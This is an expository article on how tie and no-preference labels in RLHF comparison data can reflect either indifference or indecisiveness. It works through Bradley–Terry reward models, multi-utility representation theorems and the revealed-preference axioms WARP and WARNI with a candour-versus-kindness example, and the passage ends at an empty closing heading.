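# Indecisiveness and Indifference in Tie and No-Preference Labels

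## What a tie or no-preference label can mean

A person who compares two options and names neither as better may be indifferent or indecisive. An indifferent person regards the options as equally good, while an indecisive person cannot rank them but does not regard them as equal. Both often give the same answer, such as "no preference", but the two states imply different things about further choices.

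The difference between indecisiveness and indifference matters for artificial intelligence because developers train chatbots on human comparisons. An annotator reads two responses to the same request and picks the better one, or sometimes answers "tie", "equal" or "unsure". Any recorded answer without a winner is a no-preference label. It becomes a tie label when a dataset or training method treats it as "equally good".

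### How comparisons become a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of using such comparisons. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow requests. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, usually a second language model with a small added component that outputs one number for each response. Finally, the original language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

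The reward model needs a rule that connects its numbers to the annotators' choices. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If responses $i$ and $j$ have rewards $r_i$ and $r_j$, the chance that a judge prefers $i$ is

$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_i - r_j)}}.$$

Equal rewards give a chance of one half. A gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 3 about 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising

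$$-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

averaged over all pairs. A pair adds about 0.13 to the total when the chosen response leads by 2, and about 2.13 when it trails by 2, so the largest corrections come from pairs that the reward model has in the wrong order.

This formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing. It also cannot represent two responses as incomparable. Any two rewards are either equal or one is higher, so a reward model ranks every pair of responses it scores, even if annotators could not compare them. The loss also requires a chosen and a rejected response, which a no-preference label does not supply. A developer can drop the pair or use a soft label that gives each response a probability of one half. With the soft label, the loss is smallest when the two rewards are equal.

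Lambert calls the reward model a proxy objective because it stands in for preferences that nobody can write down. The last training step optimizes the language model fairly strongly against that proxy, and developers add constraints to keep the language model from exploiting the proxy's errors.

### One relation, four possibilities

Decision theory can define every term needed here from one relation, "at least as good as", also called weak preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* entry follows this convention. For options A and B, we can ask whether A is at least as good as B and whether B is at least as good as A. Each answer is yes or no, so there are four possibilities.

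| Is A at least as good as B? | Is B at least as good as A? | Relation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Strict preference for A |
| No | Yes | Strict preference for B |
| Yes | Yes | Indifference |
| No | No | Incomparability |

Completeness is the assumption that the bottom row never occurs, so for any two options, at least one is at least as good as the other. Theorists usually also assume reflexivity (every option is at least as good as itself) and transitivity (if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C). A reflexive and transitive relation is called a preorder, whether or not it is complete.

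Much of economics assumes completeness, as does Bayesian decision theory. People often make everyday choices without complete preferences. In an example from the encyclopedia entry, a person who must choose one of five objects and already knows which one she likes best does not need to rank the other four.

Here is a case closer to the work of an annotator. A writer shows a friend a weak manuscript and asks for an opinion. An annotator compares three possible responses and scores each on candour and on kindness, in that order:

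- A = (3, 1) names several of the faults, rather harshly.
- A+ = (4, 2) names more of them and does it more gently.
- B = (1, 3) is warm and nearly silent about the faults.

Suppose the annotator considers one response at least as good as another exactly when it scores at least as high on both candour and kindness. Using two scores this way is a simple case of a multi-utility representation. A+ is then better than A. But A has more candour and less kindness than B, so neither is at least as good as the other, and the annotator cannot rank them. The same is true of A+ and B.

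Options can be comparable even when there are two qualities to weigh. A different annotator might count a point of kindness as worth exactly a point of candour and add them up. A and B then both total 4, and this annotator is indifferent between them. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) makes the same observation about fruit. One consumer may be indifferent between a bundle of 3 apples and 4 oranges and a bundle of 1 apple and 7 oranges, while another finds the bundles incomparable. Apples and oranges differ in kind for both consumers, but the consumers differ in which preferences they have or lack.

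So two annotators can look at A and B, give the same answer, and mean different things by it.

### The small-improvement test

We can tell the two annotators apart by also asking whether A+ is better than B. The annotator who adds up points says yes, since A+ totals 6 and B totals 4. The annotator who requires a response to do at least as well on both qualities still has no preference.

Philosophers call the reasoning behind this question the small-improvement argument. Suppose the second answer is given, that A+ is not better than B. The earlier judgments were that neither A nor B is better than the other, and that A+ is better than A. If A and B were equally good, anything better than A, including A+, would also be better than B. But A+ is not better than B, so A and B are not equally good. Since neither is better, they are incomparable.

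According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* entry, the statistician Leonard Savage hinted at a version of this argument for preferences in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce published one in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who in 1986 described a person choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither seems better, and slightly improving the legal career does not make it better than the musical one.

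However, the test assumes transitivity, as Raleigh points out in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*. The step from "better than A" to "better than B" relies on a consequence of transitivity, that whatever is strictly preferred to an option is also strictly preferred to anything equally good. Someone committed to completeness can accept all the judgments about A, A+ and B and reject transitivity instead. They would reason that A and B are equally good because neither is better, and that transitivity fails because A+ is better than A but not better than B. The judgments are inconsistent with holding both principles, but the argument doesn't establish which one to give up. Raleigh concludes that the case for transitivity over completeness has to come from elsewhere.

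Indifference can fail to be transitive in practice. In a familiar example, a thousand cups of coffee each contain one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may call each neighbouring pair equally good. Yet the same drinker can easily tell the unsweetened cup from the sweetest, and may prefer one of them. Threshold models describe this behaviour using a single scale of utility on which people don't notice differences below a fixed size.

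A person of this sort can give exactly the same answers as the indecisive annotator, even though all of their utilities lie on one scale. Suppose the threshold is 1 and A, B and A+ have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.1. The person notices that A+ is better than A, since the gap is 1.1, but notices no difference between B and either of them.

If a second improvement raises the candour of A+ by another point, to (5, 2), the indecisive annotator prefers the new response to A+ but still cannot rank it against B. A fixed threshold cannot produce this pattern, because two noticeable improvements in a row add up to more than twice the threshold, so B cannot lie within one threshold of both A and the new response.

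People who accept the test disagree about what it detects. Ruth Chang holds that options like Raz's careers stand in a fourth positive relation, which she calls being "on a par". John Broome thinks the word "better" is vague in such cases, so it is indeterminate which relation holds. Under the table's definitions, parity falls in the bottom row because neither option is at least as good as the other. Vagueness is harder to place because it leaves the answers to the table's two questions unsettled.

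### Other reasons for naming no winner

Indifference and indecisiveness, as defined above, both describe a single person who understands the options. A tie or no-preference label can also come from someone who has not noticed a difference, does not know enough, or is not trying very hard, or from a group whose members disagree.

Differences too small to notice are probably common, since annotators often compare two outputs from the same model or from closely related models. Lambert reproduces a comparison ChatGPT showed him in which the two responses had nearly identical content. A similar case is an easy question that both models get right. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied three sets of votes from Chatbot Arena, where users judge responses from two anonymous models. Roughly 30–40% of the votes were draws. In a sample of 3,000 votes whose questions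 GPT-4.1 had graded, draws were 1.37 times as likely on the easiest questions and 1.35 times as likely on the most objective ones. Draws were almost equally likely whether the two models' ratings were close or far apart. A draw is therefore poor evidence that two *models* are equally able. It may still be good evidence that two *responses* were equally good, which would be indifference in the strict sense, but the data don't include users' reasons for choosing "draw".

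Missing knowledge produces a different kind of gap. An annotator comparing two answers about a drug dose may not know which is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences calls incompleteness "uniquely resolvable" when a complete ranking lies behind it and the person could reach that ranking by observation or reflection. Its examples of irresolvable incompleteness include whether one would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. In the manuscript case, the annotator might not know whether the writer plans to send the book to publishers next week. If learning this settles the choice between A and B, the gap was due to missing knowledge. More facts will not help an annotator who knows everything relevant and still cannot rank them. Wang treats hard choices as cases of this last kind, but acknowledges that a minority of philosophers attribute all such hardness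 to ignorance.

A tie can also mean that the annotator made little effort. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference data as judgments that people make under time pressure and possible ambiguity, and "tie" is a convenient choice for someone who has not read two long responses to the end. Such ties are hard to detect in the data because they look like ties between responses that barely differ. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) quantifies a related problem, annotators picking the wrong winner. In its model, the share of correct labels depends only on the annotators' ability squared times the spread in response quality squared. When that product is 1, annotators label about 67% of pairs correctly; when it is 10, about 84%. A careless annotator comparing very different responses can thus be as accurate as a careful one comparing similar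 responses. The calculation does not cover ties, but extending it to them is a plausible inference.

A tie label can come from a split vote among annotators who each had a clear preference. If two of four annotators prefer A and two prefer B, a dataset that stores one label per pair may record a tie. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets that keep the individual votes. It found opposed preferences, after setting aside pairs with only ties or slight preferences, in about 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Few of these looked like mistakes. More than 75% of the disagreements involved matters on which reasonable people differ, such as length, complexity or an underspecified request.

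### Why the cause could matter for training

Suppose a developer records "no preference between A and B" as a tie, and the reward model learns to give both the same reward. If it also learns from other comparisons to give A+ a higher reward than A, it must give A+ a higher reward than B. This is correct for an annotator who adds up points, but not for one who cannot rank A+ against B. In the second case, the last step of RLHF will favour blunter responses over kinder ones because of a preference the annotator does not have.

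*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that no single-number reward can represent preferences that are incomplete because they involve incommensurable values. Forced choice, in which the annotator must name a winner, hides this incompleteness without removing it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) regards forced choice as a flaw in the first step of current alignment methods.

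The other causes need different remedies. Equal rewards do little harm if the difference was too small to notice. An annotator who lacked a fact can look it up, and one who hurried can look again. A split vote raises the question of whose preference the model should follow, which a single annotator can't answer by being more careful.

A developer also can't assume that reward models will score tied responses equally. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry reward models on MultiPref and measured the probability that each model assigned to the response it scored higher. With majority-vote labels, the average was 0.79 on pairs where annotators largely agreed on a winner and 0.66 on pairs that most annotators had called a tie. Equal rewards would have given 0.50. Training on every individual vote lowered the average for ties to 0.58.

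## Theorems on representing preferences that have gaps

The annotator who wants a response to do at least as well on both candour and kindness compares responses with two functions. A multi-utility representation extends this idea to any set of functions. Write $x \succsim y$ for "x is at least as good as y". A set $U$ of functions, each giving every option a number, represents the relation when, for all options $x$ and $y$,

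$$x \succsim y \iff u(x) \ge u(y) \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

According to *Partial representations of orderings* (2024), Vladimir Levin introduced this kind of representation, and Özgür Evren and Efe Ok were the first to study it systematically.

Indifference needs $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim x$ together, so every function must give the two options the same number. A strict preference for $x$ means that every function puts $x$ at least as high as $y$ and at least one puts it higher. If the options are incomparable, both $x \succsim y$ and $y \succsim x$ fail, so some function puts $x$ higher and another puts $y$ higher. Here are the results for the three responses A = (3, 1), A+ = (4, 2) and B = (1, 3):

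| Pair | Candour | Kindness | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 4 > 3 | 2 > 1 | A+ is better |
| A and B | 3 > 1 | 1 < 3 | Incomparable |
| A+ and B | 4 > 1 | 2 < 3 | Incomparable |

This annotator is not indifferent between any two of the three responses, because no two have the same pair of scores. The annotator would be indifferent between A and a rewording of A that also scores (3, 1). For the annotator who adds up points, $U$ contains only the total, which is the same for A and B, so this annotator is indifferent between them. Incomparability can't arise with one function because it requires two functions that rank a pair of responses in opposite orders.

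Every set $U$ produces a preorder. If each function puts $x$ at least as high as $y$ and $y$ at least as high as $z$, it also puts $x$ at least as high as $z$. A multi-utility representation therefore cannot describe the coffee drinker whose indifference is intransitive.

### Why one number per response is not enough

A single reward function $r$ cannot represent the indecisive annotator's preferences exactly, because either $r(A) \ge r(B)$ or $r(B) \ge r(A)$, which would make A and B comparable. A larger or more flexible reward model would have the same limitation.

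A developer who reads "no preference" as equality reaches a contradiction by another route. The annotator's three answers become

$$r(A) = r(B), \qquad r(A^+) = r(B), \qquad r(A^+) > r(A).$$

The two equations imply $r(A^+) = r(A)$, which contradicts the strict preference for A+.

Training on these labels still produces rewards, but they fit none of the labels exactly. Suppose the data contain one label for A+ over A and one soft label of one half for each of the other two pairs. If we fix B's reward at 0, the Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when A+ has a reward of about 0.76 and A about −0.76. The fitted model then gives A+ an 82% chance of beating A. It also gives A+ a 68% chance of beating B and A a 32% chance, although the annotator reported no preference for either pair. Without the two ties, the loss would keep falling as the gap between A+ and A grew.

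The contradiction depends on reading a tie as exact equality. A threshold model avoids it for these three answers, but not if the annotator still cannot rank A+ against B after A+ is noticeably improved again.

### A utility that works in one direction

It is possible to keep a single number by asking less of it. Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a counterpart of standard expected-utility theory for people who cannot compare every pair of options. His utility has to satisfy two conditions:

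- if $x$ is better than $y$, then $u(x) > u(y)$;
- if $x$ and $y$ are equally good, then $u(x) = u(y)$.

The converses can fail. Several functions satisfy both conditions for the indecisive annotator:

| Function | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candour + kindness | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 2 × candour + kindness | 7 | 10 | 5 |
| Candour + 4 × kindness | 7 | 12 | 13 |

A+ is above A in all three rows, but B is level with A in the first, below A in the second and above A+ in the third.

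None of these functions shows where the gaps are. Someone who saw only the first row might wrongly infer that the annotator is indifferent between A and B, and someone who saw only the third might wrongly infer a preference for B over A+. As Evren (2012) points out in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, a one-way utility extends the preferences to a complete ranking but doesn't characterise them.

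A one-way utility is still useful for choosing. If $x$ has the highest utility among the available options, then $x$ is undominated, because anything better would have a higher utility. A reward model that ordered every strict preference correctly and gave equally good responses equal rewards would be a one-way utility. The annotator would not prefer any other available response to its highest-scoring one. Its rankings of pairs the annotator leaves unranked would come from a particular completion, which the annotator's preferences do not determine.

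One-way utilities do not always exist. Aumann (1964), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom: A Correction*, reported that one of his original theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under stronger versions of his "Archimedean" assumption, which limits how far one consideration can outweigh another. Alcantud, Bosi and Zuanon (2015), in *Richter-Peleg multi-utility representations of preorders*, note that some preorders have no one-way utility, but prove that every preorder on a countable set has one. Text responses form a countable set because each is a finite string of characters, so for any preorder over them, a scalar reward that respects every strict preference exists in principle, though it will usually not be unique.

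### From one utility to a set of them

Later researchers looked for representations that also show the gaps. Ok (2002), in *Utility representation of an incomplete preference relation*, gave each option a vector of numbers instead of one number. He obtained continuous and semicontinuous representations for preferences that are "not too incomplete". A utility is continuous if small changes to an option change its number only slightly. Semicontinuity is weaker and allows sudden jumps in one direction.

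The general existence result needs no such limit on incompleteness. Alcantud and colleagues credit it to Evren and Ok (2011), in *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*: every preorder has a multi-utility representation. We can see why by building one. For each option $z$, define a function $u_z$ that gives 1 to every option at least as good as $z$ and 0 to the rest. For the annotator's three responses, this gives:

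| Function | A | A+ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_A$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $u_{A^+}$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $u_B$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If $x$ is at least as good as $y$, then by transitivity $x$ is at least as good as everything $y$ is at least as good as, so no function puts $y$ above $x$. If $x$ is not at least as good as $y$, then $u_y$ gives 1 to $y$ and 0 to $x$. The three functions therefore reproduce the annotator's preferences, and their definitions don't use candour or kindness.

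This construction uses a function for every option, so $U$ can be very large. Evren and Ok also studied representations with continuous or semicontinuous functions, and found the requirements "surprisingly weak" except when $U$ has to be finite. A preorder is near-complete if every set of mutually incomparable options is finite. *A topological study for the existence of lower-semicontinuous Richter-Peleg multi-utilities* (2024) reports that Evren and Ok showed that a near-complete preorder has a finite semicontinuous representation if it meets a matching continuity condition. A finite representation doesn't require near-completeness. If candour and kindness could take any positive value, infinitely many mutually incomparable responses would have scores adding up to 4, but two functions would still represent the preferences.

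Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, made stronger assumptions and got a more informative result. Their options are lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. A language model that samples its answers offers a lottery over responses in this sense. Besides reflexivity and transitivity, they assumed two standard properties:

- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not affect how they compare.
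- Continuity: if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the same holds for the lotteries that the two sequences approach.

When the outcomes form a compact metric space, which includes any finite set of outcomes, they proved that there is a set $U$ of utility functions such that

$$p \succsim q \iff \mathbb{E}_p[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_q[u] \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

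Here $\mathbb{E}_p[u]$ is the average value of $u$ when lottery $p$ selects the outcome. Each function in $U$ gives an ordinary expected-utility ranking of lotteries, and one lottery is at least as good as another only if it ranks at least as high under every function.

Suppose the annotator's preferences over lotteries take this form, with candour and kindness as the two functions. A fair coin toss between A and B has an expected score of (2, 2), so it is as good as getting a response with those scores for sure. Among three responses scoring (5, 1), (1, 5) and (2, 2), no two are comparable, but a fair coin toss between the first two has an expected score of (3, 3) and is therefore better than the third. An annotator who compares only single responses will never report this preference.

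Dubra and colleagues left open whether their result extends to "simple" lotteries, which have finitely many possible outcomes, over an arbitrary set of outcomes. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (Leonetti, 2022) showed that, under a suitable continuity condition, it does if the set is countable but can fail if the set is uncountable. The set of possible text responses is countable, so the result extends to simple lotteries over them under that condition.

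### How far preferences determine the set

Two different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. For lotteries, Leonetti describes exactly how such sets are related. If $U$ and $V$ represent the same preferences, then $\langle U \rangle = \langle V \rangle$, where $\langle U \rangle$ contains every function one can build from $U$ by multiplying functions by positive numbers, adding functions, adding constants and taking limits.

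Adding the function "candour + kindness" to $U$ therefore doesn't change the preferences, because it is the sum of two functions already in $U$. But replacing the original pair with "2 × candour + kindness" and "candour + 2 × kindness" would change them. A+ would score 10 and 8 and B would score 5 and 7, so A+ would become better than B. The preferences determine the range of acceptable trade-offs between candour and kindness, but not the number of functions in $U$.

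Without lotteries, many more sets of functions can represent the same preferences. Squaring all the candour scores preserves their order, and therefore every comparison between single responses. The 0-and-1 functions in the table above work too. A developer who recovered two reward functions from such comparisons could not conclude that the annotator had two criteria, or that those criteria were candour and kindness. Estimating the functions from labels brings further difficulties, because these theorems assume the preference relation is known.

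### Continuity conditions that force completeness

David Schmeidler proved a theorem in 1971 that seems to threaten this whole approach. It shows that some preferences can't have gaps, because continuity alone rules them out. The theorem concerns connected spaces, which do not split into two separate open pieces. An interval of real numbers is connected, but a list of separate responses is not. As Alcantud and colleagues state the theorem, a preorder on a connected space must be complete if it meets three conditions:

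1. At least one option is better than another.
2. For every $x$, the options at least as good as $x$ form a closed set, and so do the options that $x$ is at least as good as. Roughly, weak preferences survive when options approach a limit.
3. For every $x$, the options better than $x$ form an open set, and so do the options worse than $x$. Roughly, strict preferences survive small enough changes.

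The proof involves finding sets that are both open and closed. In a connected space, the only such sets are the empty set and the whole space.

Suppose $x$ is better than $y$. The set of options that are better than $y$ or worse than $x$ is open by condition 3. Adding the options exactly as good as $x$ or $y$ doesn't change the set, because anything equal to $x$ is already better than $y$ and anything equal to $y$ is worse than $x$. So the set is also closed by condition 2. It isn't empty, so every option is better than $y$ or worse than $x$.

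Now suppose $v$ and $w$ are incomparable, and take the case where $v$ is better than $y$. Repeating the argument with $v$ in place of $x$ shows that $w$ is better than $y$ or worse than $v$. It can't be worse than $v$, so it is better than $y$. The set of options worse than both $v$ and $w$ therefore contains $y$, and it is open. It is also closed, because an option equal to $v$ and no better than $w$ would make $v$ and $w$ comparable. So it is the whole space and contains $v$, which would make $v$ worse than itself. The case where $v$ is worse than $x$ works the same way in reverse.

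Economists often treat continuity as a technical convenience. Khan and Uyanık (2018), in *Topological Connectedness and Behavioral Assumptions on Preferences*, quote Schmeidler's own remark that such conditions may turn out to be very restrictive. They also note that no finite number of observations can falsify continuity, so a finite set of labels cannot show whether an annotator meets conditions 2 and 3.

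The candour-and-kindness preferences violate condition 3 if scores can vary continuously. A response scoring (3, 2) is better than one scoring (2, 2), but if the first response's kindness falls by any amount, say to 1.99, the two become incomparable. So Schmeidler's theorem does not apply, even though candour and kindness are continuous functions.

Gorno and Rivello (2020), in *Connected Incomplete Preferences*, give another example. Their options are the numbers from −1 to 1, and their two functions are $u(x) = 1 - x^2$ and $v(x) = x - x^2$. Between 0 and 0.5, $u$ falls from 1 to 0.75 while $v$ rises from 0 to 0.25, so the two options are incomparable even though both functions are continuous. A set of continuous reward functions can therefore represent gaps, and Schmeidler's theorem does not rule this out. A single reward function, continuous or not, always produces a complete ranking.

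Schmeidler's theorem does limit which preferences a set of one-way utilities can represent. Alcantud and colleagues prove that if finitely many continuous one-way utilities together represent preferences on a connected space, and at least one option is better than another, then the preferences are complete. When every function is a one-way utility, one option is better than another exactly when it scores higher on all of them. Because there are finitely many functions and all are continuous, the sets in condition 3 are open, so the theorem applies.

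Candour and kindness avoid this result because neither is a one-way utility. A response scoring (3, 2) is better than A at (3, 1), but the two have equal candour, so choosing by candour alone could return A when a better response was available. Evren notes the same problem with the sets of functions from Dubra and colleagues' theorem, which typically include functions that ignore some strict preferences.

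Alcantud and colleagues show how to turn every function into a one-way utility, though this requires infinitely many functions. They add $\alpha$ times some one-way utility to each original function, for every positive rational $\alpha$. For example, adding $\alpha$ times "candour + kindness" to kindness puts (3, 2) above (3, 1) for every $\alpha$. But it puts B above A+ only when $\alpha$ is below one half, so the set must include such values to preserve the gap between them. In general, $\alpha$ must be smaller than an option's lead in kindness divided by its deficit in the total. When scores vary continuously, that ratio can be arbitrarily close to zero, so no finite list of values is enough.

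This restriction does not apply to a short list of responses. The functions "2 × candour + kindness" and "candour + 4 × kindness" are both one-way utilities, and together they represent the annotator's preferences among A, A+ and B. However, the lotteries over those three responses form a connected space, because their probabilities can vary continuously. The restriction therefore applies again when a developer wants to represent gaps in preferences over the random behaviour of a language model.

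### Conflicting values and uncertain beliefs

Everything so far attributes gaps to conflicting values. An annotator may also have a single standard of quality but no definite probabilities for the facts that matter. Truman Bewley's model of Knightian uncertainty describes this case with one utility function $u$ and a set $P$ of probability distributions. Option $f$ is at least as good as option $g$ when

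$$\mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] \ge \mathbb{E}_p[u(g)] \text{ for every } p \in P.$$

Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, call this "indecisiveness in beliefs" and contrast it with "indecisiveness in tastes", where the person has one probability distribution and several utility functions. They identify which axioms produce the tastes model and show that, given independence and continuity, a partial form of completeness characterises the two models jointly.

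The manuscript annotator is indecisive in tastes, because she knows what each response contains and still can't settle how candour trades off against kindness. An annotator who compares two answers recommending different drug doses can be indecisive in beliefs. Suppose she knows that exactly one dose is correct, scores a correct answer 1 and a wrong one 0, and thinks the chance that the first answer is correct lies somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. The second answer has the higher expected score if that chance is 0.3 (0.7 to 0.3), but the first does if it is 0.6 (0.6 to 0.4). The ranking depends on which probability in her range she uses, so she can't compare the two answers.

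The small-improvement test gives the same result for both annotators. Suppose the first medical answer gets a clearer layout worth an extra 0.1. The expected scores become 0.4 and 0.7 at one end of her range, and 0.7 and 0.4 at the other, so the answers remain incomparable. An annotator who was sure that the chance was exactly one half would have been indifferent before the improvement and would now prefer the first answer. The test can therefore separate indifference from indecisiveness here, but it does not show whether tastes or beliefs cause the indecision, even though only the medical annotator could resolve hers by looking up a fact.

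An annotator can have both problems at once, for example by being unsure which dose is correct and also unable to weigh accuracy against a reassuring tone. In *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences*, Rudloff and Ulus (2020) work with sets of probabilities and sets of utilities together. They trace this approach to earlier models by Robert Nau and by Tsogbadral Galaabaatar and Edi Karni.

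### One person's criteria or several people's utilities

The functions in $U$ can represent one person's criteria or different people's preferences, and the mathematics is the same in both cases. Leonetti gives an example of each. Someone buying a car compares price, safety, fuel efficiency and style, while public policy often relies on the Pareto rule, which ranks one option above another only if nobody is worse off and somebody is better off.

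Evren thinks the person whom Dubra and colleagues describe behaves like a coalition of individuals who follow the Pareto rule. His own theorem produces a set of one-way utilities, and he instead interprets each of these as a possible "self" whose choices the person might make. *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness* (Miyagishima and Yoshida, 2026) applies Evren and Ok's representation to judgments about society as a whole, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

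The theorems don't settle which reading is right for a given set of preferences. One annotator might care only about candour and another only about kindness. Both have complete preferences. The candour annotator prefers A to B, the kindness annotator prefers B to A, and both prefer A+ to A. If a developer counts one response as at least as good as another only when both annotators agree that it is, the result is the same preference relation as that of the single annotator who could not rank A and B. The developer could tell from the separate votes that two decisive people disagree, but not from a dataset that stores only their shared ranking.

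## Telling indifference from indecisiveness by observed choices

The representation theorems assume a known preference relation, but a developer sees only what annotators choose. Revealed preference theory tries to infer preferences from choices. In *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, Eliaz and Ok (2006) disputed a common belief among economists that preferences inferred this way must be complete. They showed that an observer who sees enough of a person's choices can tell which pairs the person is indifferent between and which pairs the person cannot rank.

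### Choices from menus

Their theory describes a person by a choice correspondence $C$. For each menu $S$ of available options, $C(S)$ is the set of options the person might choose. We call these options "choosable" from $S$. The set is never empty, and it can contain several options because the person may be willing to take any of them.

Suppose our two annotators are each willing to choose any response unless a better one is available. The three responses are still A = (3, 1), A+ = (4, 2) and B = (1, 3), where the first number is the score for candour and the second is the score for kindness.

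| Menu | Choosable for the annotator who adds up points | Choosable for the annotator who cannot rank A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A, A+ | A+ | A+ |
| A, B | A, B | A, B |
| A+, B | A+ | A+, B |
| A, A+, B | A+ | A+, B |

The annotators agree on the first two menus and differ on the last two.

### A weaker consistency axiom

The usual test of consistent choice is the weak axiom of revealed preference (WARP). Eliaz and Ok replaced it with the weak axiom of revealed non-inferiority (WARNI). Ok and Tserenjigmid (2022), in *Indifference, indecisiveness, experimentation, and stochastic choice*, restate the two axioms in a way that makes them easy to compare. They call $x$ "C-preferred" to $y$ if $x$ is choosable from at least one menu that also contains $y$. Two options can be C-preferred to each other, as A and B are for both annotators. For any menu $S$ and any option $x$ in it, the axioms are:

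- WARP: $x \in C(S)$ if $x$ is C-preferred to **some** $y \in C(S)$.
- WARNI: $x \in C(S)$ if $x$ is C-preferred to **every** $y \in C(S)$.

The annotator who adds up points satisfies both. The indecisive annotator violates WARP when the menu has all three responses. She is willing to choose B from that menu, and A is C-preferred to B because she would choose either from the pair. WARP therefore requires her to be willing to choose A from the larger menu too, but she rejects it because A+ is available.

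She does not violate WARNI. Under that axiom, A has to be choosable from the larger menu only if it is C-preferred to both A+ and B. A is not C-preferred to A+, since she never chooses A when A+ is available.

WARNI still rules out many patterns of choice. Suppose an annotator would choose either response from A+ and B, but only A+ when A is added, perhaps because A+ looks better next to A. Her choices from the pair make B C-preferred to A+. Since A+ is the only choosable response on the larger menu, WARNI requires B to be choosable there too. WARNI also rules out cycles. Suppose she picks only A from A and B, only B from B and A+, and only A+ from A+ and A. Any response she would choose from all three is then C-preferred to the response she picks over it in one of the pairs. WARNI would make it choosable from that pair, where she rejects it.

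### Why the choices are the undominated options

Eliaz and Ok proved that choices satisfy WARNI exactly when there is a preorder under which the choosable options on every menu are the undominated ones. WARP is the corresponding condition for complete preorders, where the choosable options are those at least as good as everything else on the menu.

We call $x$ better than $y$ when only $x$ is choosable from the pair. Using this definition, we can show in three steps that WARNI is enough for finite menus.

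1. Every choosable option is undominated. Suppose $x$ is choosable from $S$ although $S$ contains a better option $y$. Then $x$ is C-preferred to $y$. Since $y$ is the only choosable option in the pair $\{x, y\}$, WARNI makes $x$ choosable from that pair too, which contradicts $y$ being better.
2. Every undominated option is choosable. If nothing in $S$ is better than $x$, then $x$ is choosable when paired with any other member of $S$. It is therefore C-preferred to everything choosable from $S$, so WARNI makes it choosable from $S$.
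3. "Better than" is transitive. Suppose $x$ is better than $y$ and $y$ is better than $z$. By step 1, only $x$ is choosable from all three. If $z$ were choosable from $\{x, z\}$, it would be C-preferred to $x$, and WARNI would make it choosable from all three, which it isn't. So $x$ is better than $z$.

Lombardi (2007), in *What Kind of Preference Maximization Does the Weak Axiom of Revealed Non-inferiority Characterize?*, connects WARNI to an idea of justified choice in which no available option is better than a chosen one, and every rejected option is worse than some chosen one. The indecisive annotator's choices from the full menu fit this description. She would choose A+ or B, and she rejects A because A+ is better, even though B is not better than A. WARP would require every choosable option to be better than every rejected one.

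### How a third option separates the two states

Undominated options depend only on strict preferences. The theorem therefore leaves a question open: if neither of two options is better, are they equally good or incomparable? Eliaz and Ok answer it by looking at how each option compares with all the others. Two options $x$ and $y$ count as indifferent if, for every option $z$,

- $x$ is better than $z$ exactly when $y$ is better than $z$, and
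- $z$ is better than $x$ exactly when $z$ is better than $y$.

If neither is better but some $z$ breaks one of these conditions, the pair is incomparable.

For the indecisive annotator, A+ is better than A but not better than B, so A and B are incomparable. A+ and B are also incomparable, because A+ is better than A and B is not. For the annotator who adds up points, A+ is better than both A and B. No response could be better or worse than only one of them, since any response with a total above 4 beats both and any response with a total below 4 loses to both.

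This extends the small-improvement test. The third option can be an improved version of either response, a worse version, or an unrelated response, as long as the annotator ranks it against one member of the pair and not the other.

Eliaz and Ok include this definition in their theorem as a condition called regularity. A preorder is regular if two options are equally good in it exactly when they compare in the same way with every other option. Ok and Tserenjigmid show that only one regular preorder fits a given set of choices, so an observer who assumes regularity can classify every unranked pair as either indifference or indecisiveness.

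Ribeiro and Riella (2016), in *Regular preorders and behavioral indifference*, examined how restrictive this assumption is. It isn't restrictive if we only want a preorder that explains the choices, because we can make any preorder regular by treating two options as equally good whenever they compare in the same way with everything else. This changes no strict preference, so it changes no choice.

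The regular preorder can, however, misdescribe the annotator. Suppose the only responses available besides A and B score (4, 4) and (0, 0). The annotator who cannot rank A and B finds the first better than both and the second worse than both. The regular preorder therefore ranks A and B as equally good, and no choice among these four responses could show that they are incomparable. Equally good responses can't be mistaken for incomparable ones if the annotator's preferences are a preorder, because anything better than one is also better than the other. Finding a separating option is therefore evidence of incomparability, but failing to find one may only mean that the menus did not include it.

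### Trades, small changes and refusals to choose

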